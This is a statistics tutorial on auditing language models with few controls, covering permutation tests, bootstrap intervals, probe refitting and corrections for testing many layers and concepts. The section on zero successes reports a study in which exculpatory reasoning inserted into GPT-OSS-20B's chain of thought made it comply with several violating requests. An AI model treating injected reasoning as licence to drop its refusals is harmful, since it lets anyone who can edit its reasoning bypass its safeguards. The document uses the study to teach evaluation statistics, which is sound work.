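| Candidates and controls | Relabellings | Smallest one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 2 and 5 | 21 | 0.048 |
| 3 and 5 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

The first row is the rank test. If the groups are equal in size and the test is two-sided, swapping the groups gives the same statistic, so the smallest possible p-value doubles. With three models in each group, it is 0.1.

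Adding candidates lowers the smallest p-value the test can reach, but the result then applies only to the group as a whole. The candidates also have to be separate units, so five versions of one base model would not count as five.

The auditor can't get the same result by multiplying separate p-values. Suppose she names two companies in advance and both outscore all five controls. Each has a p-value of 1/6, and multiplying them gives 1/36, or 0.028. The correct figure is 1/21, or 0.048, because both companies are compared with the same five controls, and low-scoring controls make both look unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values. With many controls and three times as many test cases, a nominal 5% test using Fisher's method has a false positive rate of 20.5%.

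### More shuffles are not more controls

With groups this small, the auditor can run every relabelling. If she draws 10,000 random shuffles of five models against five, she repeats each of the 252 possible relabellings about 40 times, and the smallest p-value she can get stays near 0.004.

When the controls are random directions, a researcher can draw as many distinct ones as she likes. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and used a probe to find the direction from which the answer could be read. Jiang removed that direction from the activations and measured how much the model's accuracy fell, then did the same with 500 random directions. The "+1" counts the probe's direction along with the random ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

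Jiang also drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. In a Mamba model trained on the odd-or-even task, removing one of these directions reduced accuracy by 0.0003% on average, compared with 19.2% for the probe's direction.

Those comparisons concern directions inside trained models, and Jiang had only four training runs of each kind. The 19.2% is an average over four runs, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. Adding another 10,000 random directions would lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.0001 but would give no information about how a fifth run might turn out. A permutation test comparing two types of model, with four runs of each, has only 70 relabellings, so it can't give a p-value below 0.014.

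Shuffling prompts instead of companies hides this limit. Suppose each of the six companies has 50 prompts, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts about the same company and 0.2 between the averages of normal companies. If the auditor shuffles the 300 prompts individually, there are so many relabellings that they put no practical limit on how small the p-value can be. But a test set to flag 0.1% of normal companies would then flag about 12% of them.

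### Shuffles that keep the structure

A shuffle should break only the link under test. If it also breaks other patterns in the data, the test will reject the null too easily.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked each model's attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer, by how strongly they responded in two tasks. One task was about agreeing with a user's mistake and the other was about judging false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks. If the two rankings were unrelated, about one head would appear in both lists.

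Important heads may cluster in certain layers whatever the task. If the top 15 heads for each of two tasks were spread evenly over the same three layers, which hold 24 heads, chance alone would produce an overlap of about nine. Pandey therefore shuffled head labels only within each layer, which keeps the number of important heads per layer fixed. None of the 10,000 shuffles matched the real overlap in any of the eight models tested, so p was below 0.0001 for each model, the lowest result possible with that number of shuffles.

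The within-layer shuffle rules out clustering by layer as the explanation, but it treats the heads in a layer as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for the possibility that some heads respond strongly to almost any task. Pandey also compared the overlap with that of unrelated tasks, which is more informative than the small p-value. The unrelated tasks, about sentiment and topic, gave four to seven times the overlap expected by chance, while the tasks that involved judging correctness gave 12 to 25 times.

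Restrictions can also leave very few relabellings. If five suspect models each have a matched clean sibling, the auditor should swap labels only within pairs. That leaves $2^5 = 32$ relabellings instead of 252, so the p-value cannot be lower than $1/32 \approx 0.031$.

Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, analysed 210 observations of posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. For each observation, Kopteva sorted the posts into three age bands and measured how far apart the bands were in meaning. To test whether age determined which bands were closest, Kopteva relabelled the three bands in the same way across all the observations. Kopteva points out that three labels have only six orders, so the p-value could not fall below 1/6. The p-values were 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

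Shuffling the bands separately in each observation would give $6^{210}$ relabellings, but this assumes that successive observations are independent, even though the same posts can appear in several of them. In a related test on the May data, Kopteva got a p-value of 0.006 by treating all 106 observations as independent, and 0.085 after keeping only every fourth one.

### Refitting a probe cheaply

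Refitting a probe for every shuffle can take a lot of compute. With 1,000 shuffles, 25 sets of activations (24 layers and the token embeddings) and five-fold cross-fitting, the auditor would have to fit 125,000 probes. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of whether models had seen benchmark questions in training, avoids this by using ridge regression.

Ridge regression finds the weights $w$ that minimise $\lVert Xw - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. Here $X$ holds one activation per row, $y$ holds the labels, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method shrinks the weights. The solution is

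$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The labels appear only once, at the end, so everything before $y$ stays the same when the auditor shuffles them. Cross-fitting keeps this property. To predict the label of item $i$, which belongs to fold $k$, she uses weights fitted to the items outside that fold:

$$\hat u_i = x_i^\top \left(X_{-k}^\top X_{-k} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X_{-k}^\top\, y_{-k}$$

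She can collect the multipliers of the labels into a matrix $\Pi$, with zeros wherever two items share a fold, so that all the predictions are $\hat u = \Pi y$. She computes $\Pi$ once for each layer. For any shuffled labels $y'$, $\Pi y'$ gives exactly the predictions that refitted probes would make on their held-out items.

With 2,000 items, each shuffle takes about four million multiplications per layer. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles across all the layers would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression has no such shortcut because its predictions aren't a linear function of the labels.

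Refitting the probe also affects the false positive rate. In Braun's simulations with a 5% threshold, permutation tests that refitted the probe had rates of 2.0% to 2.5%. Resampling the items without refitting the probe gave rates of 3.0% to 8.7%.

The matrix works for any set of labels, so restricted shuffles take no more computation than free ones. When labels are assigned by company, all of a company's prompts also have to stay in one fold. The shortcut only works if $\Pi$ doesn't depend on the labels. If she used the real labels to choose $\lambda$ or to balance the folds, she has to repeat those choices for every shuffle. For $\lambda$, she can prepare one matrix for each value she would consider, then choose among them separately for each shuffle.

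## Bootstrap intervals from few controls

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if the auditor collected new samples of the same size. She treats her controls as the whole population, draws a sample of the same size from them with replacement, and recomputes the result, repeating this thousands of times. The standard deviation of the recomputed results estimates the standard error, and the range containing the middle 95% of them is the *percentile interval*. A permutation test also reuses the data many times, but it shuffles the labels to estimate how the statistic would vary if the null were true.

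Hesterberg (2014) stresses in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that the bootstrap distribution centres on the observed result. It shows how precise that result is, but it doesn't show what a normal candidate would score.

### Resampling the five companies

There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ equally likely ways to draw five scores from five with replacement. Ignoring order, these give at most $\binom{9}{5} = 126$ distinct resamples, and only 56 here because two companies both scored 0.9. Most of an auditor's 10,000 resamples would therefore be duplicates, and she could list every possible resample instead.

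The full list gives a standard error of 0.080 for the control mean and a percentile interval of 0.86 to 1.18. The ordinary t interval is wider, at 0.75 to 1.25, partly because the variance of a resample averages only $(n-1)/n$ of the original variance, here 0.032 instead of 0.040. The percentile interval also does not account for the uncertainty in that variance. Hesterberg calculates that, for normal scores, these two errors together make a 95% percentile interval miss the true mean on each side 7.7% of the time with five observations, 4.8% with ten and 3.0% with forty, instead of 2.5%.

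The mistake is worse if she uses the resampled means as a null distribution. No resample can average more than 1.3, so none of her 10,000 reaches the candidate's 1.6, and she might report p < 0.0001. But she would get the same result for any candidate that outscores all five controls, which a normal candidate does one time in six. If scores follow a bell curve, this test at the 5% level flags about 29% of normal companies. As with the one-sample t-test, adding controls raises this rate, here towards 50%.

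She could instead recompute the candidate's z-score in each resample. The middle 95% of those z-scores runs from 2.1 to 16.1. A third of the resamples leave out the company that scored 1.3, and in all of those z is at least 3.8. In 1.1% of resamples all five scores are equal, so the standard deviation is zero and z is infinite. If no two companies had the same score, this would happen in $n^{1-n}$ of resamples, or 0.16% for $n = 5$. An interval that excludes zero is not evidence of favouritism either, since normal companies seldom have a z-score of exactly zero.

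She has to resample the whole comparison to simulate the null. She draws a mock candidate and five mock controls from the five real scores, then computes the mock candidate's z-score. It reaches 3.0 in 5.7% of all possible draws, about twice the t-test's 2.6%. This result still depends on the five companies representing the whole population, including its upper tail, and the method lacks the rank test's guarantee.

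### How often bootstrap intervals miss

Two refinements of the percentile interval are common. The *BCa* (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval shifts the percentiles to allow for bias and skew. The *bootstrap-t* computes a t-statistic in each resample and uses the distribution of those statistics in place of the t table. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) tested both on 10,000 samples of ten values from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. The intervals were meant to contain the true mean 95% of the time.

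| Method | Intervals containing the true mean | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| BCa | 87.7% | 1.17 |
| Student's t | 90.0% | 1.33 |
| Bootstrap-t with random positive weights | 93.1% | 1.52 |
| Ordinary bootstrap-t | 94.2% | 1.87 |

The ordinary bootstrap-t comes closest to 95%, but partly because near-constant resamples produce huge t-statistics that stretch the interval. With tied data, the interval can become infinitely long. With small whole-number counts, this happened even in some samples of 19. Owen's version in the third row avoids it by giving every observation a random positive weight, so none drops out completely. Owen also cites Fisher and Hall's earlier warning to expect trouble from the bootstrap-t with six or fewer observations.

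Student's t interval has exact coverage when the data are normal, but the BCa bootstrap interval contains the true value too rarely even then. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared the t interval with three bootstrap intervals, including BCa and the percentile interval, on nine measures of image segmentation. With ten cases, the t interval had better coverage in every comparison. Its advantage over BCa disappeared in larger samples.

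The wider literature is more favorable to the bootstrap. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) surveyed earlier comparisons and, apart from one early study, found only three in which a classical method beat the best bootstrap. One of the three used samples of 13 and 15. But an auditor has to choose a bootstrap method without knowing which will perform best. With five to ten controls, the t interval is the better default, and a bootstrap-t is worth adding if earlier data show that scores are skewed.

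### No successes in seven trials

A bootstrap interval can also have zero width. Reblitz-Richardson inserted ready-made reasoning into GPT-OSS-20B's chain of thought to see whether it would change which requests the model refused. Incriminating reasoning made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, but exculpatory reasoning didn't make it comply with any of the seven violating ones. An index of this asymmetry was 1.0, its maximum, and its bootstrap interval had zero width because the outcomes within each group were identical, so every resample gave the same index.

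If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. It is rough for small $n$ but always conservative.

| Trials without a success | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
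|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.100 |

Reblitz-Richardson used the rule of three to show that the true rate could be as high as 0.43. At $n = 7$, that is about a quarter above the exact one-sided bound. It happens to be close to 0.41, the upper end of the exact two-sided interval with 2.5% in each tail.

A later run with a graded series of exculpatory texts confirmed that the zero was misleading. Strong versions made the model comply with six of ten violating requests, and with five of ten in a replication. The original comparison had another flaw that no interval could fix. The model already refused the violating requests almost every time, whereas its refusal rate on the harmless ones had plenty of room to change.

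The same bound applies to false positives, so a detector that flags none of five clean models could still have a false positive rate as high as 45%.

Several methods give sensible intervals for proportions near 0 or 1. The *Clopper–Pearson* interval is an exact two-sided interval whose coverage never falls below the stated level. The *Wilson* interval is usually a little narrower and pulls the estimate towards one half. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes a pseudo-count bootstrap, which adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. For 0 successes in 7 trials, the upper limits of the three intervals are 0.41, 0.35 and 0.33, respectively.

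In Anglin's simulations with 10 to 250 cases, the ordinary percentile interval rarely reached 95% coverage when the true proportion was 0.95. The pseudo-count version reached it at every sample size and proportion shown. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely in simulated language-model evaluations with few questions. They prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. With seven trials, the difference is small enough that an auditor can use Clopper–Pearson, which is exact.

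### Prompts, companies or models

The unit to resample depends on the claim, as it does when counting controls. Suppose, as before, that each of the five companies has 50 prompts whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Resampling prompts within each company gives a standard error of 0.032 for the control mean, which measures the uncertainty about these five companies. For a claim about comparable companies in general, the auditor resamples whole companies, keeping each one's prompts together, and the standard error rises to 0.080.

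A *hierarchical bootstrap* draws companies with replacement, then draws prompts with replacement within each one. Here the standard error rises to 0.086 because this method counts prompt noise twice, since the differences between company averages already include it. With many prompts per company, the double counting is small and partly offsets the interval being too narrow when there are few companies, but with few prompts it can make the interval too wide.

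Anglin's simulations fit this explanation. The data were texts nested within people, and all the bootstraps in this comparison used pseudo-counts. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, resampling people gave 91.7% coverage and the hierarchical bootstrap gave 94.7%. With about three texts each, coverage was close to 95% when resampling people and consistently above 95% with the hierarchical bootstrap. A Wilson-type formula that adjusts for both clustering and the number of people did well in both settings, so proportions don't need a bootstrap.

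The hierarchy is different if all six companies appear in the same 50 prompt templates. The auditor should then draw one set of templates and use it for every company, including the candidate, so that any wording effect common to all six cancels.

Claims about a training method require resampling models as well as test examples. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Their Multi-Bootstrap resamples models and test examples separately, then scores every drawn model on every drawn example. If an experiment modifies each model, the original and modified versions stay paired. With a single model, the method can't estimate the variation between training runs, because every resample contains the same model.

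### The probe is also an estimate

When a probe produces the scores, many analyses train it once and then resample only the test items. The interval then describes that particular probe. A probe trained on other examples would have different weights and give different results, and the total variance includes both sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = E\left[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta \mid \text{probe})\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(E[\hat\theta \mid \text{probe}]\right)$$

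Here $\hat\theta$ is the reported result, such as accuracy. Resampling test items estimates only the first term. If this term contributes a standard error of 0.03, and the result varies across retrained probes with a standard deviation of 0.04, the full standard error is 0.05.

Medical statisticians meet the same problem with propensity scores, a model's estimates of how likely each patient was to receive a treatment. *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses* (2025) found in simulations that bootstrap intervals covered the true effect more than 95% of the time in small samples if the bootstrap refitted the model, but less than 95% if it kept the model fixed. The fixed-model intervals reached 95% only in larger samples. In Braun's probing simulations, resampling items while keeping the probe fixed also sometimes produced too many false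 positives.

The auditor includes the probe's variance by resampling the training examples and refitting the probe each time, repeating any choice of layer or regularisation. She has to separate training and test items before resampling, or copies of one example can end up in both sets and make the probe look more accurate than it is. Keeping the probe fixed is correct when the claim is about one detector that somebody will deploy without retraining.

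### What the repairs can and can't fix

A *parametric bootstrap* draws from a fitted distribution instead of from the observed scores. If the auditor fits a normal curve to the five companies and draws only mock candidates, she gets that curve's p-value of 0.001. If she also draws five new mock controls each time and recomputes z, she gets the t-test's 0.026. Neither simulation provides evidence that the scores are normally distributed. The parametric bootstrap is useful for statistics with no convenient formula, such as the robust z-score.

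A *smoothed bootstrap* adds random noise to each draw. Hesterberg recommends a noise standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$, here 0.089. For a mean, this exactly corrects the bootstrap's average narrowness. The smoothed bootstrap can't supply a p-value, though, because the p-value would depend mostly on how much noise is added (see "Rank and permutation tests").

Drawing $n - 1$ observations instead of $n$ corrects the same bias without adding new values. For the five companies, it raises the standard error from 0.080 to 0.089, but still no resample can include a score above 1.3. The bootstrap also fails for the highest control score, which an auditor might want to use as a threshold, because about 67% of resamples have a maximum of exactly 1.3 and the rest have a lower one.

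*Subsampling* draws fewer observations without replacement, which helps when duplicates distort the statistic. Reblitz-Richardson used it for the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use. The ordinary bootstrap duplicates texts, which lowers the rank of the data, so its estimates were too low. Subsampling worked there with 240 texts for most models. With five companies, there are only five subsamples of size four, and they give the leave-one-out results the auditor already has.

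### Measuring an effect over many prompts

The bootstrap works well for estimating the size of an effect when there are many independent units. Suppose the auditor runs all six companies through 500 independently written templates and computes, for each template, the candidate's score minus the control average. If the gaps average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, resampling templates gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.67. She can then report the size of the gap between these companies in this model with some confidence, but she still has only five controls for judging whether a gap of that size is unusual among companies.

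The bootstrap is also convenient for measures that have no simple interval formula, such as F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. Its reliability depends on the number of cases in the rarer class. Anglin simulated F1 with 10% positive cases, so a sample of 100 texts had only about ten positives. With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile interval rarely reached even 90% coverage.

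An auditor can also use Anglin's tables to plan how many cases to collect. Measuring a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 independent anomalous cases, or about 36 for a margin of ten points.

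## Correcting for many layers and concepts

So far the auditor has compared six companies on one concept at one layer. Most screens cover many more concepts and layers. Suppose she scores the companies on 20 concepts, such as trustworthiness, competence and danger, at each of the model's 32 layers. Each pairing of concept and layer is one cell, so she now has 640 tests.

By the normal curve, the rule "z above 3" should flag an average of 0.9 cells out of 640 by chance, but with five controls it flags about 17. Even a z-score of 8 would be weak evidence, because an ordinary company would have a 45% chance of exceeding 8 in at least one cell if the cells were independent and the scores normal.

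### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it to at most 5% by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/640, or 0.000078. The expected number of false positives is then at most 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent, and the probability of getting any can't exceed the expected number.

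An auditor with few controls can't meet that threshold with a rank p-value. The smallest possible rank p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so she would need at least 12,799 controls in each cell. A t-test with five controls could meet the threshold in principle, but only with a z-score of at least 15.2, where the p-value depends entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

*Holm's* method also limits the family-wise error rate and never flags fewer cells than Bonferroni. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If $m_0$ of the $m$ cells are normal, at most $m - m_0$ anomalous cells can come before the first normal one, so the limit for that cell is at most $\alpha/m_0$, the Bonferroni limit for the normal cells alone.

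The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among flagged results. For $m$ tests and a target rate $q$, the auditor finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$, then flags the results with the $k$ smallest p-values.

In this made-up example, she tests ten concepts at one layer, with enough controls to get small p-values. The other five p-values are all above 0.2.

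| Order | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0180 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |

Bonferroni flags one concept, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg five.

In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe on a network that predicts protein structure could find the places where drugs bind. They made 18 comparisons between groups of proteins and corrected the p-values with Holm's method. Nine comparisons remained significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.015 or less. The tenth-smallest p-value was 0.0255, which would pass an uncorrected 5% test, but Holm's method multiplies it by nine, giving 0.23. The team had chosen the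 18 comparisons before seeing the results. Narrowing the list afterwards to those that looked promising would have made the correction too weak.

Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict, but it still works poorly with few controls. At a 5% target with 19 controls, it flags nothing unless the candidate outscores every control in all 640 cells. With 99 controls, it flags either no cells or at least 128.

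The share of false discoveries also depends on what the auditor counts as a discovery. Suppose one concept is truly anomalous at all 32 layers and another is falsely flagged at one layer. Only 1 of the 33 flagged concept-layer pairs (3%) is false, but one of the two concepts she reports is false too. She should therefore compute one p-value per concept, covering all its layers, before applying the method.

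### Six companies in every test

The 640 tests all use the same six companies. If the five controls happen to score alike, their standard deviation is too small at several neighbouring layers, so one coincidence inflates several of the candidate's z-scores. The candidate's own quirks also carry over from layer to layer.

This dependence doesn't change the average number of false flags, but it changes how they are spread across audits.

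| How the 640 cells relate | Average false flags at "z above 3" | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 17 | nearly 100% |
| Layers identical, concepts independent | 17 | 41% |
| All identical | 17 | 2.6% |

A real screen will usually lie between these extremes. In the second row, flags come in groups of 32, so a false positive would look like a concept flagged at every layer. The auditor also can't use the 640 z-scores as the large pool that an empirical null needs (see "Pooling and shrinking variance estimates"), because they come from only six companies.

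Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any dependence, but they correct for all 640 tests even if the layers repeat one another. Benjamini–Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Bates and colleagues proved that it works when many candidates are ranked against one shared set of controls, but their proof doesn't cover one candidate tested across many layers and concepts. A stricter version that works under any dependence divides the target false discovery rate by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/640$, which is about 7.

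Even a valid procedure controls the false discovery rate only on average over audits. When the cells are strongly dependent, most audits of normal companies will flag nothing and a few will flag dozens of cells.

### The maximum statistic

Westfall and Young published a method in 1993 that takes account of the dependence and needs far fewer controls. The auditor puts each control through the same search as the candidate and compares their best results:

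1. She lists every cell she will search, here 640.
2. She scores the candidate and all $n$ controls in every cell.
3. She standardises the scores within each cell, so that cells with large raw scores don't dominate.
4. For each company, she keeps only its highest standardised score, $M_i$. Different companies can have their maximum in different cells.
5. She ranks the candidate's maximum among the controls' maxima:

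$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \ge 1 : M_i \ge M_0\}}{n+1}$$

With 19 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, whether the search covers 640 layer-concept cells or a million. If the candidate is a model, reaching 0.05 requires 19 clean models, each scored in all 640 cells. With five controls, the p-value can't fall below 1/6.

The proof for ordinary rank p-values also applies to whole rows of scores. If the candidate is normal, swapping its row of 640 scores with a control's leaves the joint distribution of the rows unchanged. The row maxima are therefore exchangeable too. Correlations between layers and concepts affect every row in the same way, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate them.

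She can also find which cells are responsible by flagging each one where the candidate's standardised score exceeds all 19 control maxima. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% even if the candidate is anomalous in some cells, provided that its scores in the other cells are jointly exchangeable with the controls'. For a false flag, the candidate's score in a normal cell would have to exceed every control's maximum over all 640 cells, which is at least as hard as exceeding their maxima over the normal cells alone.

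A larger search still reduces power, because it raises the controls' maxima. With normal scores and 640 independent cells, the candidate would typically need a z-score of about 5.0 against the other 19 companies. If the 32 layers were identical, about 3.4 would be enough. A Bonferroni-corrected t-test with 19 controls would require 4.9 in both cases.

A wider search also makes exchangeability harder to defend, because the companies have to be comparable on all 20 concepts. If one concept is "danger" and the candidate is the only company that makes aircraft engines, it may have the highest maximum for a harmless reason. The auditor has to drop that concept or find other controls before she scores anything.

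### Putting cells on a common scale

Step 3 can invalidate the test if it treats the candidate differently from the controls. The natural mistake is to standardise all scores with the mean and standard deviation of the controls. Each control then helps set the scale used to score it, but the candidate does not. With 19 controls, no control can score above $18/\sqrt{19} = 4.13$, while the candidate's score has no limit. If the scores are normal and the 640 cells are independent, an ordinary candidate scores higher than all 19 controls about 85% of the time instead of 5%.

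The remedy is to use all $n+1$ companies:

$$Z_{ic} = \frac{s_{ic} - \bar s_c}{\hat\sigma_c}$$

where $s_{ic}$ is the score of company $i$ in cell $c$, and $\bar s_c$ and $\hat\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the companies, candidate included. Swapping the candidate with a control leaves both unchanged.

"What a z-score means with three to thirty controls" showed that including the candidate shrinks its z-score, but this does not affect the p-value here. The auditor could instead compare each company with the other $n$, but the resulting statistic is the same increasing function of the pooled z-score in every cell. The companies' maxima would therefore rank in the same order, and the p-value would be identical.

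She can also safely use means and standard deviations from companies that are not in the test. Another safe option is to moderate the standard deviations, so that a few cells with small standard deviations don't dominate, as long as she computes the moderated values from all the companies, treating them all the same way.

Ranks within each cell are a poor choice. Each cell has a top-ranked company, so with 640 independent cells and 20 companies, each normal company would rank first in about 32 cells. Nearly every company's best rank would then be first, and the ties would push the p-value to 1.

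### Do models converge?

The same correction has changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, their activations come to represent the world in the same way, even when one model handles text and another handles images. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between language and vision models rose with model size. Researchers typically computed such a score for every pair of layers and reported the highest.

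Deeper models offer more pairs to choose from, so their best pair looks better by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that if chance scores have mean $\mu$ and a spread governed by $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs satisfies

$$E[\max] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$, whether or not the pairs are independent. Wider models cause a separate problem. With a fixed number of inputs, some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions even when the two sets of activations are unrelated.

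They recalibrated 204 pairs of models, made from 12 language models and 17 vision models, using 1,024 images with matching text. For each pair of models, they found the highest similarity over all pairs of layers. They then shuffled which text went with which image, applied the same shuffle at every layer, and found the highest similarity again. Repeating this gave a null distribution for the maximum. The calibrated score is

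$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

where $T$ is the observed maximum and $\tau$ is the level that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. In simulations with unrelated activations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

Every pair of models remained significantly similar. What changed was the relation between similarity and the language model's capability.

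| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall geometry of all 1,024 items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Whether each item has the same ten closest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but that the evidence for convergence in overall geometry largely disappears after calibration. The calibration corrects for both width and layer search, so the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 doesn't measure the effect of the search alone. The 12 language models come from only three families, so these correlations are based on far fewer than 204 independent units.

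In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) used the same calibration but disputed the conclusion that convergence is only local. They linked all 1,024 items into a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects every item with the least total distance, and counted the links two models shared. This measure covers the whole dataset, and it too rose with model size after calibration. The trend flattened when they also required link lengths to agree, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. They argue that models increasingly agree on which items are related, but much less on how far apart they are.

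The study also shows how much the choice of correction can matter. With 500 shuffles, no p-value could fall below 1/501, or about 0.002. Bonferroni requires a p-value of about 0.00025 for 204 pairs, so it would have found no significant results. Benjamini–Hochberg found all 204 significant, because it compares the largest p-value with 0.05. An auditor can lower the minimum p-value by running more shuffles, but she can't create more companies.

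### Agreement between adjacent layers

Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and with it much of their noise, so an effect that appears at several layers in a row is weaker evidence than researchers often assume.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested a common rule of this kind, which assumes a signal first appears at the first of three consecutive layers where a probe beats its chance threshold. They simulated networks with 65 stages in which a weak signal entered at stage 20. The rule put the signal's first appearance at stage 22 when the noise at each stage was independent, but at stage 1 when the noise at neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9. Requiring five consecutive stages gave the right answer.

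They then measured how often noise alone triggers such rules in the 48 blocks of the real protein network. They shuffled the labels 100 times, applying each shuffle to every block, and tested each shuffled run against thresholds set from the other 99.

| Consecutive blocks required | Shuffled runs flagged | Expected if blocks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
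| 5 | 4–7% | about 0.001% |

Correlation between layers makes a false positive somewhere less likely but makes long runs of false positives much more likely. An auditor who treats the layers as independent and multiplies 0.05 by itself three times will underestimate the probability of a run by a factor of more than 20.

The number five came from one simulation and held up in one protein network, so it can't be assumed safe in general. With only 100 shuffled runs in each group, the measured rates are also uncertain by several percentage points. A language model with more layers or stronger correlation might need ten. The auditor can avoid choosing a number by finding each company's longest run of high scores and ranking the candidate's among the controls'.

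### Adding up evidence across cells

The maximum is a good statistic when an effect is strong in a few cells, but a sum is better when the effect is weak everywhere. The usual sum is Stouffer's method, which adds $m$ z-scores and divides by $\sqrt{m}$. The result is another z-score if the originals are independent, but if they have correlation $\rho$, its variance is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ instead of 1. With 32 layers and a correlation of 0.9 between them, the combined score has a standard deviation of 5.4. A company with a z-score of 1 at every layer gets a combined score of 5.7, so it is about one standard deviation above average, not 5.7.

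*SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) combines z-scores to detect watermarks, hidden marks that identify text as machine-written. The method marks a text by steering the model's activations along directions for grammatical structure, such as the passive voice. The detector measures a new text on seven of these directions, discards every z-score below 0.5, and combines the rest with Stouffer's formula.

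Discarding the low scores biases the sum upwards. If the seven z-scores were independent and normal, unmarked texts would average about 1.6 instead of 0, and about 29% of them would exceed the detector's threshold of 2. Harel-Canada and Sahai correct for this by running 100 unmarked texts through the same steps and standardising the combined score against the results, which also accounts for correlations between directions. However, they calculated their false positive rate of 2.3% from a normal curve and checked it on the same 100 texts, where it amounts to two or three false alarms.

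Scan statistics go further and search for the most anomalous group of cells. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, applied one to BERT and OPT, two language models that are now old. They gave each activation in each test sentence a rank p-value against true sentences, then searched for the set of sentences and nodes (single dimensions of the activation) with the largest excess of small p-values. The score for a set of $N$ p-values, of which $N_\alpha$ are below $\alpha$, is

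$$\frac{|N_\alpha - N\alpha|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

This score behaves like a z-score when the set is chosen in advance and the p-values are independent, but not when the set is found by a search. A layer of OPT has 4,096 nodes, so about 205 of them will have p-values below 0.05 on a normal sentence. If a search selects exactly those nodes, their score is 62.

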